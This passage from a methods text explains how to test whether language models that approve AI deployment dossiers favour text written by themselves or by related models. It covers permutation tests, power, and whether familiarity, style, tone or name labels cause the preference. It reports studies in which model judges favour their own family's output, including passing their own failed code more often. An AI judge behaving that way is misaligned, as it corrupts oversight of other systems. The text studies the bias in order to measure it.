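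If each developer supplies several models, the analysis can also separate self-preference from family preference by adding a term for a model reading its own text. Żatuchin added a family term to the 2024 data in which models answered questions from two passages. The estimated preference for a model's own passage rose from 14.8 to 20.3 points, and the estimated preference for a passage by another model in the same family was 16.3 points. The first estimate was lower because it compared a model's own passages with a group that included passages by others in its family, which the model also favoured.

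### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how often a premium at least as large as the observed one would appear if kinship made no difference. The experimenters keep all the approval rates but change which approving model counts as related to which writing model. They calculate the premium for every possible matching and count how many of these premiums are at least as large as the observed one.

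With three developers, there are six possible matchings. In the worked example, the true matching gives a premium of 6 points, three others give 0, and two give −3. Only the true matching gives a premium that high, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

With three developers, the *p*-value cannot be lower than 1/6, because the true matching is always one of the six possible matchings. Even a premium of 40 points would have a *p*-value of 1/6.

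| Developers | Possible matchings | Lowest possible *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |

With four developers, the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the true matching gives the highest premium of all 24. With five, the true matching can meet the threshold without ranking first. The tests are one-sided and can detect only a positive premium.

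Eight developers can be matched in 40,320 ways, so it is easier to draw a random sample of matchings than to test them all. If none of 600 random matchings reaches the observed premium, the *p*-value is 1/601, because the true matching is also counted. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that leaving it out makes *p*-values too low, which matters most when researchers run many tests.

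To test for a writer effect, the experimenters use a different shuffle. Within each brief, they randomly reassign the writers' names among the dossiers, keeping all the decisions on one dossier together, and recalculate each writer's average. In the worked example, the averages run from 32% to 52%, a spread of 20 points. If none of 9,999 random reassignments gives a spread at least that large, the *p*-value is 1/10,000.

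This test can give a clear answer with only three writing models because it compares them over 50 briefs. If the difference in approval between A's and C's dossiers has a standard deviation of 40 points across briefs, the mean difference over 50 briefs has a standard error of 40/√50, or about 5.7 points. A mean difference of 20 points would then be hard to attribute to chance. The result applies only to the three models tested.

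### Why single decisions are the wrong unit

Testing the same-family premium on the thousands of individual decisions can overstate the evidence for it, as happened in the reanalysis of choices between human-written and model-written descriptions. When Żatuchin analysed single choices, the premium for a model's own text had a *z*-score of 3.9, which chance would produce about once in 10,000 times. The permutation test on the cells of the same data gave *p* = 0.14, because 17 of the 120 possible matchings had a premium at least as large.

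The two results differ because the first analysis treats every choice as independent evidence about kinship. The variance between cells was about four times what random variation in single choices could explain. Some of it came from quirks of particular pairings, and repeated runs of the same pairing also gave different results. In a test on single choices, a few such quirks on the diagonal can look like a general preference. Grouping the choices by item did not fix this, because the quirks are specific to pairs of models.

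Awuni and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their four families. Shuffling within prompts gave *p* = 0.0002, while shuffling the family labels gave *p* = 0.038, close to the lowest value that four families allow. The first result is good evidence that these families would show the same pattern on new prompts. The claim that models in general favour their relatives depends on the second result, which is much weaker evidence.

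With 50 briefs, experimenters can establish that approver A approves writer A's dossiers unusually often. To show that this happens because the two models are related, they need to find the same pattern in models from many developers.

### Why adding models helps more than adding runs

For a full table with *k* writing models and *k* approving models, one of each from every developer, the standard error of the same-family premium is:

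standard error = √[(σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1)]

Here σ is the noise inherent to the cells, *p* is the typical approval rate and *n* is the number of independent decisions per cell. Adding decisions shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding models shrinks the whole expression.

The next table uses Żatuchin's planning values of 3.7 points for cell noise and 70% for the typical rate. The last column gives the published chance that the permutation test detects a 5-point premium.

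| Models in each role | Decisions per cell | Total decisions | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 2.5 points | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 2.0 points | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 1.9 points | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 1.9 points | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 1.6 points | 92% |

A test with eight models in each role performs as well as one with five models in each role and fifteen times as many decisions per cell, and it needs about a sixth as many decisions in total. These figures are for one version of each dossier.

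The three developers in the worked example are far too few. With the same cell noise and 200 decisions per cell, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the 95% interval around the 6-point premium would run from about −5 to 17. Żatuchin suggests that three models are enough to detect a premium of 10 points, but the permutation test can't confirm this, because with three models its *p*-value can't fall below 1/6. Many published estimates of family preference are also smaller than 10 points. Detecting a premium of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 18 models in each role, and few studies could include that many.

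The noise in approval decisions may also be higher. It was 5.9 points in the film descriptions that Żatuchin reanalysed. Experimenters can estimate the noise from a pilot by fitting the model and subtracting the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* from the variance it leaves unexplained. With three language models, this estimate is very rough because the nine cells leave only three degrees of freedom after the fit.

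The 200 decisions in a cell may also carry less information than the formula assumes, because they include four runs on each dossier, so *n* should be the effective sample size.

Anand describes the same limit for benchmarks in which a model scores other models' answers. Adding judges can reduce the error from a particular judge's bias toward a particular system, but adding questions can't. On MT-Bench, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not have reached a slightly higher reliability target with any number of questions.

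This error almost disappeared when the judges chose between two answers. But approval experiments can't simply adopt that format, because choosing the better of two dossiers is a different task from deciding whether an ambulance service should deploy the assistant.

### Repeating the tests on the gap effect

So far the example covers only gap dossiers. Suppose every approving model accepts 90% of the complete dossiers, whoever wrote them. The gap effect then depends heavily on the writer:

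| Dossiers written by | Approved, complete | Approved, with the gap | Gap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| B | 90% | 42% | 48 points |
| C | 90% | 32% | 58 points |

The choice of writing model affects the gap effect more here than whether the writing and approving models are from the same family. A researcher who used only A's model as the writer would report a gap effect of 38 points, and one who used only C's would report 58, a difference of 20 points. The gap effect averages 44 points when the two models are from the same family and 50 when they are not, a difference of 6 points.

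To test this, the experimenters calculate a gap effect for every cell and run both permutation tests again. They need a new estimate of the noise because the gap effect combines the random variation of two approval rates. If the same-family premium also raised approval of the complete dossiers by 6 points, the two shifts would cancel, and the gap effect would show no premium.

Writing models may well affect the two versions differently. In the cover-letter study, almost all the writers used simpler language for strong candidates than for weaker ones. A model drafting freely could similarly change its language when it describes a system with weaker evidence. The shared text of a hybrid dossier largely prevents this.

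Gap effects can also differ because approval rates can't exceed 100%. A's gap dossiers have a 52% approval rate and C's have 32%, so the odds of approval are about 2.3 times as high for A's. If the odds for complete dossiers differed by the same factor, the approval rates might be 93% for A's and 86% for C's. The gap effects would then be 41 and 54 points, even though A's writing had the same relative advantage in odds in both versions.

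Statisticians know this problem from other fields. *Non-significant p-values?* shows that a logistic regression model with no interaction on the log-odds scale still produces one when its results are converted to probabilities. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that a change of scale can remove some interactions.

The experimenters should therefore compare the writers in both percentage points and log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the worked example, the gap effects in log-odds are 2.12 for A's dossiers, 2.52 for B's and 2.95 for C's. These still differ clearly, so the limit of the percentage scale does not explain the differences. If they had been equal, the experimenters could have concluded that the writers change the level of approval but not the relative effect of the missing evidence.

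### What each result allows experimenters to conclude

The tests can give several combinations of results, and each one supports different claims about the approving models.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Writers have similar approval rates and gap effects, with narrow intervals | The choice among these writing models matters little, and the experimenters can pool their dossiers. An effect common to all of them is still possible if there are no human-written dossiers. |
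| Writers differ in approval rates but not in gap effects | The gap effect is usable, but claims about the level of approval hold only for the writer in question. |
| Writers differ in gap effects | The study has no single gap effect. It should report one for each writer and look for the cause. |
| Same-family premium in approval rates but not in gap effects | Comparisons of how lenient approving models are need to remove the premium. Comparisons of their gap effects can stand. |
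| Smaller gap effects for dossiers by a relative | Approving models are less sensitive to missing evidence when a relative wrote the dossier. With few developers, this applies only to the pairs tested. |
| Large differences between pairings that kinship doesn't explain | The ranking of approving models may depend on the writer, so the study should publish the whole table. |
| No clear differences, with wide intervals | The study can't say whether the writing model matters. It should report the smallest effect it could have detected. |

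The same results may match different rows of this table depending on whether they are measured in log-odds or percentage points, and with several approving models and two versions there are dozens of possible comparisons. The experimenters should choose their main comparisons and scale before they collect any data. Otherwise they could easily find a writer effect, or avoid finding one, by trying enough combinations.

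## Finding which trait of the writing model is responsible

In the worked example, approving models accepted 52% of the gap dossiers by A's writing model and 32% of those by C's, and each favoured its own developer's dossiers by 6 points. These figures alone are not enough to identify the cause. A's text may be easier for the approving models to predict, they may prefer its surface style, its tone may be more confident, or something in the file may name the writer. The cause matters because an editor can change the tone and a script can delete a name, but it is hard to make a text less familiar to a model. All the tests below assume that the dossiers already match the fact sheet claim by claim.

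### Familiarity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. The *mean log-probability per token* measures how predictable a text of *T* tokens is to that model:

mean log-probability = (1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

The value is never above 0, and values nearer 0 mean more predictable text. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of this value. Related models have similar training, so they probably predict each other's text well, and they may rate it higher because it is predictable.

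Awuni and colleagues calculated this measure for the first 400 characters of each answer in their study of four model families. It averaged −0.69 when the judge and the writer came from the same family and −1.38 when they did not, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. Adding predictability to the study's regression, alongside its other controls, cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer from the judge's own family therefore had 35% higher odds of support before predictability was added and 12% higher odds afterward.

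This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. In this kind of regression, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. Shared training data could also make a related model's text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, in which case making a text more predictable would not make the judge favor it more. Predictable text may also be clearer, which a judge is right to reward. The study acknowledges that a real test would change predictability while holding quality constant.

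Other evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failed code as other models' failed code. For medical answers the ratio was 1.03, or almost no preference. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. When judges compared answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

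Experimenters can change the predictability of dossiers directly. They ask one writing model for ten paraphrases of each model-written passage, discard any that alter a fact, and keep the ones most and least predictable to the approving model. Readers who don't know which is which then check that both are equally clear. The writer and the facts are the same in both versions, so if the approving model accepts more of the predictable dossiers, familiarity matters. The test needs an approving model that reports probabilities for text it is given, which usually means one with open weights. An open model from the same family is only a rough substitute for a closed one.

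### Surface style

Measuring how much style contributes to self-preference requires separating style from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Surface* with *gold judgments*, the combined verdicts of three models that had not written any of the answers. They defined self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment favored that answer.

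The subtraction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, but its answers won 54.5% under the gold judgments, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing its choices only with those of the rival model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which chose Qwen's answers in 50.0%, would suggest mild self-preference.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one common style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and measured self-preference again.

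| Judge | Common style | Self-preference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Self-preference fell by 30% to 62% but never disappeared. The results for the larger models are weak evidence, since a drop of 0.8 points over 500 prompts is a net change of four decisions. The gold judgments agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons. Rewriting also changes how predictable an answer is to the judge, so the experiment can't separate style from familiarity.

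In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it recovered when they removed the stylistic differences more completely. They suggest that models can recognise and favour their own answers at several levels of meaning. Perhaps a judge that can no longer go by the wording relies more on content, and favours the answer closest to what it would have written. Dossiers with fixed facts differ much less in content, which leaves much less room for this effect.

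A dossier study can normalise style in two stages and measure approvals after each. First, a script gives every dossier the same headings, lists and punctuation, which can't alter any facts. Then a model unrelated to the writing or approving models rewrites all the shared text in one plain style, and the experimenters check the claims again. If the 20-point difference between A's and C's dossiers falls to 17 after the script and 6 after the rewrite, formatting accounts for about 3 points and wording for about 11. The 11 points would include any effect of familiarity or tone, because the rewrite evens those out too.

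### Tone

Two dossiers can report the same accuracy figure in very different tones, and tone affects how models review documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a more confident and a less confident tone, with instructions to keep the claims, evidence and length the same. Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time, and all six tended to score the confident versions higher. Rewrites that imitated native or non-native English changed the scores much less, and the direction of the change varied between models.

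The setup is close to a dossier experiment because each reviewer saw only one version and had to assess the work it described. However, the cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging much more than the confident ones did. The original papers had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. Much of the effect may therefore be a penalty for heavy hedging.

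Hedges can also change what a text claims. On an automatic check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Deleting the hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious score to 0.935, so those words explained only part of the gap. In a safety document, "a dispatcher can overrule the assistant" and "a dispatcher should generally be able to overrule the assistant" are different claims, so it is reasonable for an approving model to treat them differently.

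Tone can affect a model's yes-or-no judgments as well as its scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assessed job interviews with identical technical content. It credited candidates with at least basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 confident interviews and 2 of 11 hedged ones. With so few interviews, the exact difference is unreliable.

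Neither study tested a promotional tone or the frank tone of a developer who volunteers bad news. An approving model might trust a frank system card more than a glowing one, so experimenters shouldn't assume that a confident tone always helps.

### Stated authorship

A label that names the writer can change a verdict even when the text is identical. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and 13 language models then chose which of the two versions better matched a given style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

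| Evaluators | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 556 people | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

All 13 models favoured whichever passage had the human label. The effect persisted when the labels read simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it. In a follow-up, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels made a difference of 25.8 points.

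The effect would probably be smaller in a deployment decision. Literary style has no objective standard, so readers may rely on the author's identity when they have little else to judge by, and Haverals and Martin limit their claims to that setting. The models also had to choose between two passages with contrasting labels, while a model deciding whether to approve a deployment reads one dossier. Finally, models may have learned to associate creativity with humans, as many people do, but creativity isn't expected in a table of test results.

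One detail weakens the first of these reasons. GPT-4's version of a passage that was supposed to avoid the letter "e" contained it nine times, which anyone could check by counting. The models still chose that version in 28.9% of runs with the correct labels and 63.9% with swapped labels, while people's preference for it fell from 38.7% to 18.2%. This may be a special case because language models are poor at counting letters, but it shows that labels can sway a judgment even when the relevant fact is checkable.

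*Same Text, Different Filename* tested file names, a case closer to dossiers, and found much smaller effects. Three current models rated an exam answer, a teaching assignment, an article about junior chess and part of a popular book. When the file name mentioned an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rating was 0.09 points lower (out of 10) than with human or neutral names, Gemini 4 Argon's was 0.20 lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 0.12 higher. Some effects on single documents were larger. Sonnet rated the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, but the book extract 0.56 points lower.

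In a small exploratory check, the effect of naming Claude in the file name depended on how the document reached the model. It raised Sonnet's rating of the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25 through one service, made no difference when the text was pasted in through another, and lowered the rating from 4.77 to 4.49 when the file was uploaded.

The dossiers in a crossed design should not name their writers, so a label can explain a writer effect only if one was left in a file name, the document properties or the text. Experimenters can search for such traces and remove them. An approving model may still guess who wrote a dossier, and experimenters can test whether such a belief would matter by labeling dossiers with false names. If approver A accepts B's dossiers more often when they are labeled with A's name, its belief about who wrote them affects its decision.

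Real model names also have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text, and Gemini itself gave up to 21 points more to text labelled "Claude". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real names therefore can't separate self-preference from reputation. An experiment should show every name to every approving model. A name that raises approval from all of them has a good reputation, while one that raises approval only from the model it belongs to suggests self-preference.

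### The trait-transfer test

The decisive test is to give each writing model the others' traits and see whether approvals follow the trait or the writer. For tone, every writing model drafts every brief from the fact sheet twice, once candidly and once promotionally. In an invented example, the accuracy result from the ambulance pilot might read:

> *Candid:* On archived calls, the assistant chose the same priority level as a senior dispatcher 91% of the time. When the line was noisy, this fell to 84%.

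> *Promotional:* On archived calls, the assistant matched a senior dispatcher's priority level an impressive 91% of the time, and a strong 84% even when the line was noisy.

As in any hybrid dossier, the complete and gap versions differ only in the human-written red-team passage. Fifty briefs, three writing models, two tones and two versions make 600 dossiers. The experimenters compare the two tones with each other, because comparing a rewritten dossier with an original would also measure the side effects of rewriting, which RATE was designed to cancel.

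The prompt should list the features to change, such as evaluative adjectives and emphatic verbs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used detailed instructions like these because a model told only to imitate a style may produce a stereotype or distort the content. They also counted hedges and emphatic words to confirm that the tone had changed. In a dossier study, these counts should be similar for every writing model. If C's promotional dossiers have half as many emphatic words as A's, the two models have not written in the same tone.

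Here are two possible sets of results for the gap dossiers, averaged over the approving models. All figures are invented.

| Written by | Usual tone | Result 1: candid | Result 1: promotional | Result 2: candid | Result 2: promotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 33% | 51% | 49% | 55% |
| B | 42% | 32% | 52% | 39% | 45% |
| C | 32% | 31% | 50% | 29% | 35% |

In the first result, a promotional tone adds about 19 points to approval whoever wrote the text, and A's and C's dossiers differ by no more than 2 points when they share a tone. A's model got more approvals because it usually writes promotionally. In the second result, a promotional tone adds 6 points for every writer, but A's dossiers remain 20 points ahead of C's in both tones, so something other than tone must explain that gap.

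The second result shows that an effect of tone on approvals is not enough to explain why approvals differ between writers. The writers must also differ in their usual tone, and the difference in approvals must shrink when they write in the same tone.

With 50 briefs, only a large shrinkage can be detected. Under the variation assumed earlier, the difference between A and C has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the change in that difference has a standard error of about 8 points if the two measurements vary independently. A fall from 20 points to 2 would be convincing, but a fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance.

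Experimenters can re-estimate the same-family premium separately for each tone. If the premium disappears when all the writers share a tone, the tone caused it; otherwise, the result suggests familiarity or features nobody has thought of. With only three developers, the premium is too uncertain for this test to settle much.

The same design works for other traits. To test a whole house style, experimenters can give C's model several of A's dossiers written from other briefs and ask it to write the ambulance dossier in that style. If approvals rise to A's level, the style is responsible. If they don't, C's model may have copied only the obvious features, so experimenters should check whether the attribution classifier now labels C's text as A's.

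It may be tempting to skip these extra dossiers and check whether tone and approval correlate in the existing ones. But A's dossiers may be more promotional, more predictable and better formatted all at once, and a correlation can't separate those traits. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result for panels of judges. In a simple model, the scores are

*x* = *uq* + *vc*

where *q* is the quality of a text, *c* is a surface trait such as length, and *u* and *v* describe how the judges respond to each. If *q* and *c* are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and *u* and *v* are perpendicular and equally long, rotating *u* and *v* together leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Even unlimited scores can't identify which direction is quality. With two versions of one text that differ only in the trait, *q* cancels and the difference shows the response to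 *c*. This works only as well as the rewrite does, since any accidental change in quality counts as a response to the trait.

### Adjusting for features nobody listed

Experimenters sometimes suspect a particular feature but can't rewrite the dossiers without changing others. If some of the ambulance dossiers end with a promise of continued monitoring, those dossiers may also be longer, warmer and different in ways nobody has named. Two methods from causal inference try to adjust for such differences, but both run into trouble because a complete numerical description of a text also reveals whether it contains the promise. Controlling for that description leaves no comparable texts with and without the promise.

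Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from the internal representation *R* that a language model computes as it writes. For Llama 3 8B, they use the 4,096 numbers in the last layer at the last token. A neural network learns a shorter summary, *f*(*R*), containing what predicts the outcome beyond the feature of interest. Let *Y* be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let *T* be 1 if the promise is present. From the summary, the method estimates the approval rates with and without the promise, μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub>, and the probability π that the promise is present. The estimated effect is the average over all texts of:

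μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> + *T*(*Y* − μ<sub>1</sub>)/π − (1 − *T*)(*Y* − μ<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − π)

The last two terms correct errors in the predicted approval rates. They give more weight to texts that unexpectedly contain or lack the promise.

The method requires a model with open weights and deterministic settings, so that *R* fully determines the text. Dossiers from a closed model can still be used, because an open model can repeat them word for word and supply its own representation. The critical assumption is *separability*, meaning that the feature could change while everything else that affects approval stayed the same. Separability fails if every dossier with the promise also leaves out the weaker accuracy figure. It also fails if the feature is the writer's identity, which determines all the other traits, so the method can estimate the effect of a promise but not the effect of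 being written by A.

In simulations with 4,000 politicians' biographies, the method was accurate when separability held, and it also worked with 1,000 texts. When separability failed, it and the older methods all performed badly. Many values of π close to 0 or 1 are a warning sign. On real survey data, the method estimated that mentioning military service raised a politician's rating by 4.9 points out of 100. Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and an implausible 45.7.

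Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use ordinary text embeddings as controls instead of the writing model's own representation. They first predict each number in the embedding from the feature, then subtract the prediction:

adjusted number = original number − value predicted from the feature

For a feature that is either present or absent, this roughly means subtracting each group's average from the embeddings in that group. The feature is then harder to predict from the adjusted embedding, which the analysis can control for.

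This *covariate residualization* rests on three assumptions. Texts with the same adjusted embedding must have a real chance of either having or lacking the feature. Among those texts, the other traits of the ones with the feature and the ones without it may differ by at most a small distance δ. Approval must change by at most *L* for each unit of distance in those traits. The error in the estimated effect is then at most 2*L*δ. If δ is 0.1 and *L* is 50 points per unit, the error is at most 10 points. The formula guarantees a small error only if *L*δ is small, and experimenters can't observe *L* or δ directly.

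The subtraction can also remove information that the analysis needs. If dossiers with the promise are consistently longer, subtracting each group's average removes that difference from the controls, and the estimated effect of the promise may include an effect of length. In the formula, this makes δ large. The published validation does not rule out the problem, because Feldman and colleagues simulated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, which favours their method.

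Both methods treat texts as independent and were tested on thousands of them, while the crossed design has 150 shared texts from 50 briefs. Approval experiments also have an advantage over surveys, because the approving model can read each new dossier. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, had to predict how people would respond to rewritten posts because no one had responded to them. For a closing promise, a script can add the sentence to a random half of the dossiers and delete it from the rest, which tests its effect without either adjustment. The statistical methods are more useful for traits spread through the whole text, and even then mainly for suggesting what to vary in the next set of dossiers.
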